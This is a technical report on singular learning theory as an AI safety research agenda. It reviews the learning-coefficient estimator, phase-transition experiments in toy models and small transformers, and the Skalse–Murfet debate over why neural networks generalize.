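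Correct training data may therefore not be enough, at least for a while. The authors argued that human values are complex, so many datasets may allow simpler and dangerous substitutes. But the formula does not establish that misaligned solutions have lower learning coefficients, and applying it to training requires assuming that SGD favors the same solutions as the posterior. The authors also considered the objections that alignment may not need such an understanding of networks and that this understanding may be unachievable. They replied that earlier dangerous technologies had needed more than shallow empirical knowledge, and that the project's difficulty does not make it unnecessary.

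In July 2025, Hoogland wrote in *SLT for AI Safety* that the methods for aligning models and for making them more capable are now essentially the same apart from the data. He described a chain in which structure in the data shapes the geometry of the loss, which shapes the course of training, which shapes the algorithms in the final network. Transitions were the agenda's organizing idea in 2023, but in this version they belong to just one of the chain's four parts. The new emphasis is closer to what Kosoy had asked for, although Murfet was already moving that way before her review.

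The long-term aim had also grown from detecting bad structures to choosing data that produce good ones, which Hoogland called "patterning". This makes the worry about capabilities harder to dismiss, because a method for instilling good values could also be used to instill new abilities. Hoogland conceded in *SLT for AI Safety* that such progress would not guarantee safety on its own and would increase the burden of risk on other areas of safety research.

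The 2023 post had asked which measurements would best reveal transitions. Hoogland's 2025 talk offered one kind, called susceptibilities. Researchers change the mix of training data slightly, for instance by adding a little more computer code, and estimate how quickly some property of the model responds. For a change of size h,

new value ≈ old value + susceptibility × h

This works for small changes, but Soares was worried about large ones. Hoogland suggested that adding terms in h² and higher powers might be enough, as it often is in physics. Phase transitions are difficult for that approach because the estimate describes how a model responds near its current parameters and can miss a jump to a different region.

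## Did the first experiments support the proposal?

Developmental interpretability depended on measuring the learning coefficient λ of a trained network, but nobody had a reliable way to do this when the agenda appeared in July 2023. A month later, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) proposed the estimator that later experiments used.

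### The estimator

The idea is to start from trained weights w*, move them around at random, and record how much the loss rises on average. Where a network is very degenerate, many moves barely change the loss, so the average rise is small. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the sampled weights − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a version of the posterior that stays close to w*:

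weight of w ∝ e^(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

The factor β weakens the influence of the data. With n = 100,000, β is about 0.087, so the data have the influence of about 8,700 samples. The number γ works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the weights back toward w*.

A model with one parameter shows why the formula gives λ. Without the spring, if the loss is w², the samples follow a bell curve. Their average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the result is 1/4. Both results match the exact values of λ.

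Any β would work in these examples. The choice of 1/log n comes from Watanabe's work on the Bayesian information criterion. He proved that at this value the average of n·Lₙ(w) agrees with the free energy in its two largest terms, nL + λ log n, so subtracting the loss term and dividing by log n leaves λ. The estimate still has a random error, which shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand samples to a million reduces it by less than a third.

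Nobody can sample exactly from this distribution for a large network, so Lau and colleagues approximated it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a random batch of data, as in ordinary training, but also pulls them back toward w* and adds random noise whose variance equals the step size. The loss climbs at first and then levels off. They discard the losses from the climb and average the rest.

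### How the settings change the answer

If the steps are too small or too few, the loss is still climbing when the averaging starts, and the estimate comes out too low. Steps that are too large make the estimate too high or cause the calculation to fail. The weights can also move into a region with lower loss than w*, which can produce a negative estimate, although a true λ is never negative.

A stronger pull toward the trained weights keeps the sampler from leaving the minimum, but it can hide the minimum's geometry. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which used the estimator to follow small networks learning to sort, says that the samples have to cover the whole minimum without reaching neighboring minima.

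The effect of the spring is easy to calculate for a direction in which the loss rises as (h/2)·x², where h is the curvature. That direction adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. It counts for the full ½ if nβh is much larger than γ, and for almost nothing if nβh is much smaller. The exact λ counts every such direction in full, however slight the curvature. In practice, then, the estimator treats weakly curved directions as flat, and γ helps to decide where "weakly" begins.

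The settings have varied a good deal. Lau and colleagues set γ to 100 for a small language model and to 1 for other networks. For the language model, they set β to 1/log 100, where 100 was the number of texts in each training batch. If n is also 100, a direction with curvature 1 adds only 0.09 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Estimates with different settings are therefore not comparable, and even with the same settings the absolute number may mean little.

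Lau and colleagues conjectured that the quantity they estimate equals the true local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ. They left the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

### Checks against known values

The 2023 version of the paper claimed only that the estimator ranks solutions correctly. On a toy problem with known coefficients, it gave the more degenerate solution the lower value on average. In another experiment, a network with about 1.9 million weights was trained to recognize handwritten digits, 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, a variant designed to find degenerate solutions. The estimates were lower for entropy-SGD, as expected. This was a fair test of the sampling but a weak test of the theory, because entropy-SGD minimizes a local free energy very close to the one the estimator is built from.

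All the estimates were around 1,000, a tiny fraction of the number of weights. That fits the claim that trained networks are highly degenerate, although part of the gap between the estimates and the weight count could come from weakly curved directions that the estimator leaves out.

In a later revision, with Zach Furman and George Wang as additional authors, Lau and colleagues made a stronger claim. They generated up to 100 random deep linear networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and compared their estimates with the exact learning coefficients from a formula Miki Aoyagi had derived. The estimates closely matched the exact values across the whole range. The agreement held when they trained the networks with SGD instead of using the exact solution.

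This is the best evidence that the estimator works, but it has two limits. Lau and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of steps separately for each network size, following advice they had based largely on deep linear networks. Also, Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the lowest value among all the perfect solutions, while the estimator measures the value at one of them. They did not expect the two to differ much but were not sure. *From Global to Local* (2025) has since shown how to compute exact local values in these networks and notes that they need not equal the global one, so a repeat of the check could compare the estimates with the exact local values.

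The authors also tested whether rescaling ReLU neurons leaves the estimate unchanged, as it does λ. They rescaled two layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. To make this feasible, they had to adjust the step size for each weight by hand, using the scaling factor they had just applied. In a real network, nobody knows the right factors. Later work adjusts the step sizes automatically. For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a form of SGLD that adapts them as it runs.

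For ordinary networks there are no exact values to compare with. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs with different SGD settings. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower λ̂ and better accuracy on new images. In most of these runs the training loss had reached zero, so it could not be used to distinguish the networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites this ability to separate networks with similar losses as the main finding.

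The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on five repetitions per setting. It also shows only that λ̂ and accuracy move together when the training method changes, and many other measures of flatness might do the same.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues published the first real test of phase transitions in October 2023, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied a small network that was one of the agenda's motivating examples. Their main version stores six features in two numbers. Each input contains exactly one feature, with a value between 0 and 1. The network has a two-dimensional vector and a bias for each feature, for a total of 18 parameters.

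Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction. In a 6-gon, the six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon and the network represents every feature. In a 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth feature. Another 5-gon has a positive bias, and the network always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is that feature's average value.

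| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5-gon with a positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The exact values come from counting the directions that can raise the loss. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so at most 17 of the 18 directions can raise it, and the 6-gon has λ = 17/2, half that number. In the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias can also vary slightly without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

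The 6-gon is more accurate but more complex, so it should overtake the 5-gon as data accumulate. The free energies of the two are equal when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

which happens at n = 601. The 2.75 is there because the prior favors small weights and the 6-gon needs larger ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the constant terms of the free energy are poorly understood and assumed that the prior dominates them. It matters quite a lot, since without the 2.75 the crossing would be at about 445.

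The researchers then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets for each sample size n. Most of the posterior weight moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. This is the most impressive result of the period, because the theory predicted a specific number that the sampling could easily have shown to be wrong.

However, the paper defines the network's probabilities using half the squared error, while the losses in the table use all of it. With half, the predicted crossing moves to about 1,300. So the match holds if the sampling program also used the whole squared error, which seems likely given the result but differs from the paper's definition. The result also concerns only one transition in a network with 18 parameters. Below 400 samples, the researchers could no longer classify the samples reliably and advised against reading much into the comparison.

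### What SGD did in the same network

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 samples. They started it close to a 4-gon, a poor solution, so that it could pass through several others. The loss fell in steps, and on each plateau the weights matched one of the known polygons. A second set of 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, showed the same pattern. The polygons therefore organize both Bayesian learning and SGD in this model, as Chen and colleagues had hoped.

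But no SGD run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the one transition that Chen and colleagues had confirmed in the posterior. At 1,000 samples, their formula favors the 6-gon over the 5-gon by about 1,700 to 1. They suggested that the regions around such solutions may lie far apart or have a high barrier between them, so SGD could jump from one to the other but is very unlikely to do so at any one step.

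In the experiments, SGD did move from the plain 5-gon to the one with a positive bias. But by the same formula, the posterior at 1,000 samples still favors the plain 5-gon by about 30 to 1, and it would not favor the one with a positive bias until about 1,600 samples. So SGD made a transition that had not yet occurred in the posterior, and skipped one that already had.

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis says that whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another, the Bayesian posterior would make the same switch at some number of samples. Six of the eight jumps observed in SGD had a matching Bayesian transition. The other two cases were inconclusive because the predicted switches came at so few samples that small errors in the learning coefficient λ or the constants could remove them.

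This is weaker support than it sounds. SGD normally lowers the loss, so the main test is whether λ rises, and many theories of learning predict that networks move from simple solutions to complex ones. The hypothesis also doesn't predict when SGD will jump or which jump it will make. Anyone trying to anticipate a dangerous change during training would need to know both.

The experiment was also a useful test of the estimator. In the runs that had transitions, about a quarter of the 30, λ̂ rose each time the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues described the two curves as opposing staircases. The loss curve already showed all of these transitions, so λ̂ revealed no new ones, but it added the interpretation that the network was becoming more complex.

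The estimates at the known polygons were 6% to 17% too high. They also made the 5-gon with a positive bias look more complex than the 6-gon, although the two have the same λ, but that difference is within the noise. To get this close, the researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of polygons, over a hundredfold range, and discarded sampling runs that had drifted to a lower loss. They could not do this while following SGD, because they did not know in advance which polygon the network would visit next, so they used one fixed setting, and some of the estimates were negative. The estimates still put the solutions in the right order, so the staircases are good evidence of whether λ rose or fell at each step, but not of how much it changed.

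### Stages in small transformers

Researchers next looked for stages in networks that process language. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues first released as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, followed two kinds of transformer through training. One was a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. The other learned linear regression in context, meaning that it had to work out a new linear rule from the examples in each input.

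The researchers estimated λ repeatedly during training and used changes in the curve to divide training into stages. They then examined the network's internals and behavior in each stage. Most stages coincided with significant changes that they could interpret, so they concluded that the division was meaningful and not an accident of the measurement.

The agenda had promised to try this first, and it worked well enough to justify going on. It differs from the pentagon experiment as evidence for the theory, because nobody had calculated from Watanabe's formula how many stages there should be, when they should begin, or what the network should learn in them. The researchers found the stages in the curve and explained them afterwards. A network changes in many ways during training, and a researcher who looks at enough of these changes will probably find one that matches almost any boundary.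 A stricter test would compare the boundaries from λ̂ with boundaries placed at random, or ask people to identify the changes without seeing the curve.

The fairest baseline for λ̂ is the ordinary loss curve, which takes almost no effort to record. When a change already shows up there, such as the bump that accompanies induction heads, λ̂ mostly confirms what a careful look at the loss would suggest. Its value for safety depends on whether it can detect changes that don't show up in the loss. Murfet expected such changes in large models.

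Measuring the local learning coefficient during training also raises a mathematical problem. Its definition, restated in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), applies at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one because its loss is still falling. The program still returns a number, which may well track something real about the landscape, but the theorem that gives λ its meaning does not cover it.

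### One attention head at a time

A single λ̂ for a whole network cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) addressed this in the same two-layer language models. Its weight-refined coefficient measures the complexity of one component, such as an attention head, and its data-refined coefficient measures complexity with respect to a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. The curves for different heads looked alike early in training, then diverged, with distinctive patterns for different types of head. The data-refined version showed heads specializing in particular kinds of data during training.

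This evidence is somewhat stronger than the evidence from the stages, because researchers can identify a head's type by other methods and check whether the curves agree. It also brought the work closer to interpretability researchers' goal of finding where in a network something happens. But it only describes heads in a very small model, and the theory did not predict which pattern would belong to which type.

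### Independent tests with mixed results

Most of these early papers came from the Melbourne group, Timaeus or their collaborators. Other researchers have since used the estimator, sometimes for purposes unrelated to alignment. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, applies it to networks that solve equations from physics.

Lakkapragada tried to predict the timing of transitions quantitatively, which the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis does not do. In chemistry, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy. He proposed that the time a network takes to change depends in the same way on the drop in its free energy. He tested this on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule much later.

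He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, which took a week of computing, and 168 of them grokked. When he plotted the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy, the points sloped downward with a lot of scatter. He counted this as consistent with his hypothesis. But his formula, as written, predicts an upward slope if the effective temperature is positive. The chemical law also concerns the height of the barrier between two states, not the difference between their energies, and he left measuring the barriers to future work.

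Lakkapragada then repeated the test on 60 copies of the toy model of superposition. This time the slope was upward, but it was downward when he used a cruder method to detect the transitions. He called the result inconclusive, which is fair. The reversal shows how much can depend on how a researcher identifies transitions, even in a network known for clear ones.

His tests of the estimator itself are more informative. For networks made of two matrices with a narrow layer of width r between them, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². His estimates followed 87.3r − 0.43r², a curve of the right shape but about 13% too low. This fits the earlier results on deep linear networks, allowing for less careful tuning.

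For polynomials, his estimates fell well below the theoretical value of about half the number of coefficients, probably because high powers of small numbers are tiny. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so changing its coefficient barely affects the loss. With 500 samples and γ = 1, that direction is practically flat under the formula given earlier. Lakkapragada thought the narrow range of inputs made the model singular, but it can't have, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, however short.

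In this polynomial example, the right answer is known and the model is not singular, yet the estimator still indicates a large amount of degeneracy. The failure matters for neural networks too, because nobody can tell from λ̂ alone how much of a network's apparent degeneracy comes from directions that are exactly free and how much from directions that are only very weakly curved. The difference may be unimportant for some purposes, such as compressing a model, but it matters for deciding whether an experiment supports singular learning theory in particular or any theory in which flat solutions are simple.

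### From measuring to steering, and to larger models

More recent work has tried to control λ, the local learning coefficient, as well as measure it. When several algorithms fit the training data equally well, *Patterning* (2026) changes the data to alter their coefficients, which should change which algorithm the posterior favors. It uses susceptibilities to predict the effect of each change. Such experiments are a better test than identifying stages from a curve, because the researchers have to commit to an outcome before they train the network. If SGD repeatedly learns the algorithm they selected, the objection that they are explaining results after the fact is much weaker.

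The other question is whether larger models develop in the same way. The language models in the 2024 experiments had about three million parameters. In a model with billions, many small changes might overlap instead of forming a few clear stages. By 2026 researchers had begun to work at that size, applying the local learning coefficient and related susceptibility methods to models from the open Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion.

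*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists what this work had left unchecked:

- Nobody had compared the estimates with a mechanism that other researchers had identified independently in a model of that size.
- There was no standard for how far the sampling may move the weights, which is the problem of choosing γ and the step size again.
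- Nobody had separated the estimate from the Fisher information, a much older measure of sensitivity.

The last of these is the most serious for the theory. Around an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ̂ depends only on the curvatures and the settings, and the Fisher information already describes them. To show that singular learning theory explains the results in a large model, researchers would have to find cases where the two measures disagree and λ̂ is more informative.

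## Does the theory explain why neural networks generalize?

Hoogland and Carroll had introduced alignment readers to singular learning theory as an explanation of why neural networks generalize. In November 2023, Skalse rejected that explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He had worked on generalization a few years earlier and believed he already knew the real reason. Murfet, Hoogland and Carroll all replied, and by the end they and Skalse disagreed about much less than a reader would expect from the title.

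### The puzzle

Skalse compared a polynomial with a neural network. If you fit a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points, about 450,000 degrees of freedom are left over, and most of the curves that pass through the points will be useless for predicting new ones. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images, and adding parameters usually improves its performance.

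Redundant parameters reduce the number of functions a network can compute, but not by enough to explain why networks generalize. As evidence, Skalse noted that a network can often fit the real training images together with randomly labeled test images. The network can therefore compute functions that are right on all the training data and useless on the test data, but training somehow avoids them. In a 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks can memorize random labels perfectly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits their paper with ending theorists' optimism, and Louis (2025) still uses the result to introduce the problem in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*.

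One reader objected to the polynomial half of the comparison. In many regression tasks, adding higher-degree terms makes predictions worse until the polynomial can fit every data point, and then improves them. This pattern, called double descent, means that neural networks aren't the only oversized models that can generalize. It weakens the contrast Skalse drew but doesn't explain why networks do so well on images and text.

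### The exchange about VC dimension

Readers had raised a related doubt in comments on Hoogland's January 2023 post. One thought statistical learning theory already had a good measure of complexity in the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. Describing the same lines with a hundred redundant parameters wouldn't change that number, so the reader didn't see why different parameters giving the same function should be a problem for the classical theory.

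A proponent of singular learning theory answered that VC bounds cover the worst case over everything a model could learn. Networks that can memorize random labels have such a high VC dimension that the bounds become useless. The number of examples the bounds require grows like d/ε², where d is the VC dimension and ε is the permitted gap between the learner's error and the best possible error. If a network can fit every yes-or-no labeling of 50,000 images, d is at least 50,000, so guaranteeing an error within 0.1 of the best possible would take roughly 5 million images, ignoring constants.

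The reader accepted this but pointed out that the post had made a different argument. Parameter symmetries are a problem for the BIC, which counts parameters, but not for VC theory, which doesn't. The proponent agreed.

They also disagreed about the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the true distribution of the data. The reader considered this dependence a weakness, because anyone who already knew the distribution would have nothing left to learn. The proponent considered it a strength, because the same network generalizes on real labels and fails on random ones, and a measure that ignores the data would have the same value in both cases. Both are right, for different purposes. λ can help explain why a network generalized, but guaranteeing in advance that it will would require a way to bound λ from a limited sample.

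The proponent argued that simple solutions take up more volume in the loss landscape, so learning finds them, and that simple solutions generalize best. On this point, the proponent went further than the theorems do. Skalse criticized the first step of the argument.

### Skalse's argument

When many functions fit the training data, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it picks. Skalse argued that a Bayesian learner's bias comes from the prior over parameters and from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide range of maps, so Skalse concluded that they leave out both things that determine generalization and therefore can't explain it.

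He accepted that a Bayesian learner has a low expected error when its implicit prior suits the problem. He called the theory's generalization bound a "Bayesian sleight of hand" because it doesn't show whether a neural network's implicit prior suits the problems we face.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by the claim that the theory ignores the map. The learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map. Changing the map usually changes λ, and with it the expected error λ/n. Foré thought Skalse had instead shown that deep learning researchers want to know something the theory does not currently explain, and suggested that as a better title.

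Foré's point about the coefficient and Skalse's point about the theorems are both right. Watanabe proved that the excess error is about λ/n whatever the map is. Learning anything specific to neural networks requires working out λ for their maps and for the kinds of data people train them on.

### The polynomial example

Skalse made his case with a learning machine that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree four:

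f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all pass through the only data point, (1, 1), and the constant 1 is intuitively the simplest. Skalse said that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. The machine would then tend to learn the most complicated of the five functions.

He first published the example with the constant term depending on one parameter and x⁴ on a product of five, then reversed it after a reader told him that this version favored the constant. The mistake helps his case, because the two versions can compute exactly the same polynomials but have opposite biases.

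Nobody in the discussion worked out the coefficients. The calculation below is original to this report and uses squared error and a prior that is positive around all the solutions.

With the single data point, the loss is the square of

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1

A given change in θ₁ always changes this sum by the same amount. The perfect fits therefore form a smooth surface with only one direction leading off it, and λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit. On Skalse's own data, x⁴ and the constant function therefore have the same λ.

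This is because λ measures how freely the parameters can move without changing the loss, and with one data point they can move between quite different functions. A reader of Hoogland's January post had noticed the same difficulty and distinguished parameter changes that preserve the function from those that preserve only the fit to the training data. To compare the five functions themselves, we can spread the inputs over many values and take each function in turn as the truth. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the polynomial's five coefficients.

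Each of these coefficients adds 1/2 to λ. The parameters that produce a coefficient form a smooth surface if its true value is nonzero, and something like the cross-shaped minimum described earlier if it is zero. In that earlier example, λ was also 1/2 but the multiplicity m was 2. When a coefficient is a product of k parameters and its true value is zero, m = k. The total λ is 5/2 for all five functions, and only the multiplicity differs: 7 for the constant, 8 for x, 9 for x², 10 for x³ and 11 for x⁴.

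So x⁴ doesn't have the lowest learning coefficient. Skalse was right that moving any one of the other 14 parameters from zero leaves x⁴ unchanged, but only some of them can be moved together. Each of the five functions has ten free directions at a typical point.

The bias towards x⁴ is still real. It enters the free energy formula through the smaller term, −(m−1) log log n, which is lower for x⁴ than for the constant by 4 log log n. One can also calculate it without the formula. If each parameter is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, the prior probability that all five polynomial coefficients are within 0.01 of those of x⁴ is about 51 times the corresponding probability for the constant. The point (1, 1) doesn't change this ratio, because both functions fit it.

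The calculation does go against another of Skalse's conclusions, that this machine should generalize worse than one without redundant parameters. An ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients has λ = 5/2 and m = 1. Skalse's machine has the same error to leading order, and the next term slightly favors his machine for all five functions. His worry applies when there are only a few samples and the true function is the constant one. That is the setting he wanted to explain, and the leading terms of the formula don't describe it.

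### An example in which λ itself misleads

Skalse's general point doesn't depend on the smaller terms. A machine with two parameters is enough:

f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴

It computes x⁴ when a = 0 and b = 0, and the constant 1 when a = 1 and b = −1. Both functions pass through (1, 1). Suppose again that the inputs are spread out. Near x⁴, the loss behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant, small changes in b change b³ proportionally, so the loss is approximately quadratic in both parameters and λ is 1. The more complicated function, x⁴, now has the lower learning coefficient.

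The table gives the prior odds of x⁴ over the constant for both machines, with every parameter between −2 and 2.

| Machine | Polynomial coefficients within 0.01 | Within 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skalse's, with equal λ and different m | 51 to 1 | 251 to 1 |
| a + (1 + b³)x⁴, with different λ | 65 to 1 | 1,390 to 1 |

Both machines are biased towards x⁴. As the tolerance shrinks, a difference in λ increases the odds by a power of the tolerance, but a difference in m increases them only by a power of the logarithm of the tolerance.

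Cubing a instead of b, which gives (1 + a³) + bx⁴, swaps the two values of λ. Both machines are consistent with Watanabe's theorems, so a low λ can't imply a simple function unless we assume something about how the parameters represent functions.

### Murfet's two questions

In his reply to Skalse, Murfet separated two questions that people run together when they talk about the generalization puzzle:

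- (i) How can a model with far more parameters than it seems to need generalize at all, when a criterion like the BIC penalizes every parameter?
- (ii) Why do neural networks, out of all such models, generalize well in practice?

He thought singular learning theory came close to answering (i), because λ can be far smaller than half the number of parameters. Lau and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network with about 1.9 million weights on 60,000 images, and estimated its λ at around 1,000, which gives a λ/n of about 0.017. Using half the number of weights instead of λ gives about 16, far above the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten digits at random. These formulas can't be relied on for a network with more weights than images, but they show how much the result depends on whether you use λ or half the number of weights.

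Even for (i), Murfet acknowledged the familiar gaps: the reliance on large n, the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD, and Watanabe's condition on the variability of the log-ratio. He said the question was clear enough to him that he didn't feel driven to settle these points himself, but he hoped others would.

Murfet conceded point (ii). An answer would have to include results specific to neural networks, and the theory had only a few: learning coefficients for small tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's forthcoming work on deep linear networks, where the learning coefficient stays bounded however many layers there are. Murfet considered these far from sufficient. Nobody could say what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". He also accepted the complaint that the introductory posts had led readers to think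 the theory already had an answer.

Skalse replied that he couldn't have described his own criticism better, and later added a note to his post sending readers to Murfet's comment. He didn't find (i) very mysterious. He argued that an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, so the number of parameters shouldn't worry anyone. That is a reasonable view for a committed Bayesian, but it is less helpful to someone who learned statistics from the BIC and wants to know what was wrong with it. Watanabe's work answers that question precisely.

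Murfet still thought the theory had made some progress on (ii) by reducing it to a smaller problem. If you draw one parameter setting at random from the posterior, its expected error on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the best available loss and ν is the singular fluctuation. Question (ii) then becomes why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant and not trivial, but he thought that studying the parameter-function map would get closer to an answer.

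### Two kinds of simplicity

When Skalse called a function simple, he meant roughly that it had low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function on a fixed universal computer. Murfet argued that λ instead measures how hard it is to improve a solution that is already nearly right.

The volume law makes this exact. Halving the loss tolerance keeps about one part in 2^λ of the near-optimal volume, and specifying which part takes λ bits. In the two-parameter machine above, each halving takes 2/3 of a bit near x⁴ and one bit near the constant.

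Murfet used this to explain that the overall size of a region affects only the constant term of the free energy, while the penalty for refinement grows with n. He was correcting the common idea that the posterior favors solutions with a low λ because they occupy large regions. Skalse replied that he too thought of λ as a local property, a kind of flatness around a point.

Learning from limited data depends on both the number of bits needed to locate a solution roughly and the number needed for each halving of the tolerance. Suppose solution A takes 30 bits to locate and 2 bits per halving, while solution B takes 10 bits to locate and 4 bits per halving. B needs fewer bits in total until the tolerance has been halved ten times, to about 1/1,000, which corresponds to about 1,000 samples. After that, A needs fewer. λ correctly predicts that a learner will choose A given enough samples, but with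 only a few hundred the learner would choose B.

One commenter replied that if networks learn functions that are simple as measured by λ, then singular learning theory is the better theory of deep learning, regardless of those functions' Kolmogorov complexity. Skalse objected that a function doesn't have a single λ, because the value depends on the machine that represents it. He also believed that networks tend to learn functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, since otherwise they wouldn't generalize. He acknowledged that this argument assumes that real problems mostly have short descriptions, which mathematics can't prove.

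Skalse also admitted that he used "Kolmogorov complexity" loosely. No program can calculate it in general, so a network can't be following it exactly. He expected that fully connected networks instead favor functions that small Boolean circuits can compute, but nobody had verified this.

### Are neural networks different from the polynomial?

Hoogland suspected that the example was pathological. He told Skalse that every point of the polynomial machine has the same symmetries, so it lacks the weight-specific ones he had emphasized in January. A ReLU network with one input can have such symmetries. Its graph is a line made of straight pieces joined at corners. If two neighboring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and this hidden corner can slide along the line as far as the next corner without changing the network's output. Simpler functions have more hidden corners, so they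 should have more of this local freedom.

This is a good reason to expect λ and simplicity to go together in ReLU networks. But the polynomial machine isn't quite as uniform as Hoogland said. The settings with θ₂θ₃ = 1 form a smooth curve, and those with θ₂θ₃ = 0 form a cross, which is why their multiplicities differ. The machine's local symmetries even favor simplicity somewhat, since a polynomial with five nonzero coefficients has m = 1 and the machine therefore favors any of the five single-term functions over it. But local symmetries don't always favor simplicity. In a + (1 + b³)x⁴, the extra freedom exists only at b = 0, and it belongs to the more complicated of the two functions.

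Skalse agreed that simpler functions probably do have more local freedom in neural networks, and Hoogland agreed that one could build a machine in which they don't. Hoogland compared the choice of model to the choice of universal computer in Kolmogorov's definition. Changing the computer changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, and he offered a "wild conjecture" that something similar holds for learning coefficients. Skalse thought the conjecture as stated was trivially true, because the coefficients within any one model have a maximum and a minimum. A stronger version, in which different models rank functions in the same order, would fail for the two machines in which a and b trade places, but it might still hold among the network designs people use.

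Hoogland hoped that most details of a network's design might be unimportant, just as very different materials behave alike near a critical point if they share the same symmetries. Skalse doubted this because fully connected networks generalize differently from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole image, and older language models generalize differently from transformers. He thought these differences might well affect how likely a model is to develop goals of its own.

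Carroll also considered the polynomial pathological and expected λ to track Kolmogorov complexity reasonably well in practice. He cited his own experiment, in which one node had a higher posterior probability than two. Skalse said he believed this too, and objected only to the idea that the theory's mathematics had established it.

### The argument from narrow networks

Another commenter tried to derive a preference for simplicity from the theory itself. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and a network with four is learning from them. The learner has a spare neuron, which gives it the extra freedom Carroll called node degeneracy. It would have none of this freedom if the data came from a four-neuron network. Data from a narrower network therefore give the learner a lower λ.

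Counting parameters in Carroll's two-input ReLU networks, after allowing for rescaling, shows that a neuron the true function needs generally adds 3/2 to λ, while a spare neuron with zero outgoing weight adds at most 1/2. Each spare neuron therefore makes λ at least 1 lower than it would be if the function needed that neuron, which reduces the expected excess error by at least 1/n.

Skalse asked whether this simply assumed that neural networks share our expectations about the world. The commenter said it assumed only that small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. Skalse replied that the two assumptions are equivalent if networks favor functions that smaller networks can compute, and he thought that premise wouldn't be hard to justify.

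For question (ii), this is the most useful of the replies, because it is about neural networks and λ does decrease as simplicity increases. But the derivation covers only one kind of simplicity, the number of neurons, and does not explain why photographs or English sentences resemble the output of a small network.

### Skalse's own explanation

Skalse offered an explanation with two parts. The parameter-function map of a neural network is strongly biased towards simple functions, so that if you choose the weights at random, the probability of getting a function f is very roughly

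P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is its complexity in bits. And training by SGD resembles choosing at random among the weights that fit the training data, at least among those not too far from zero. Putting these together, training will probably find a simple function that fits.

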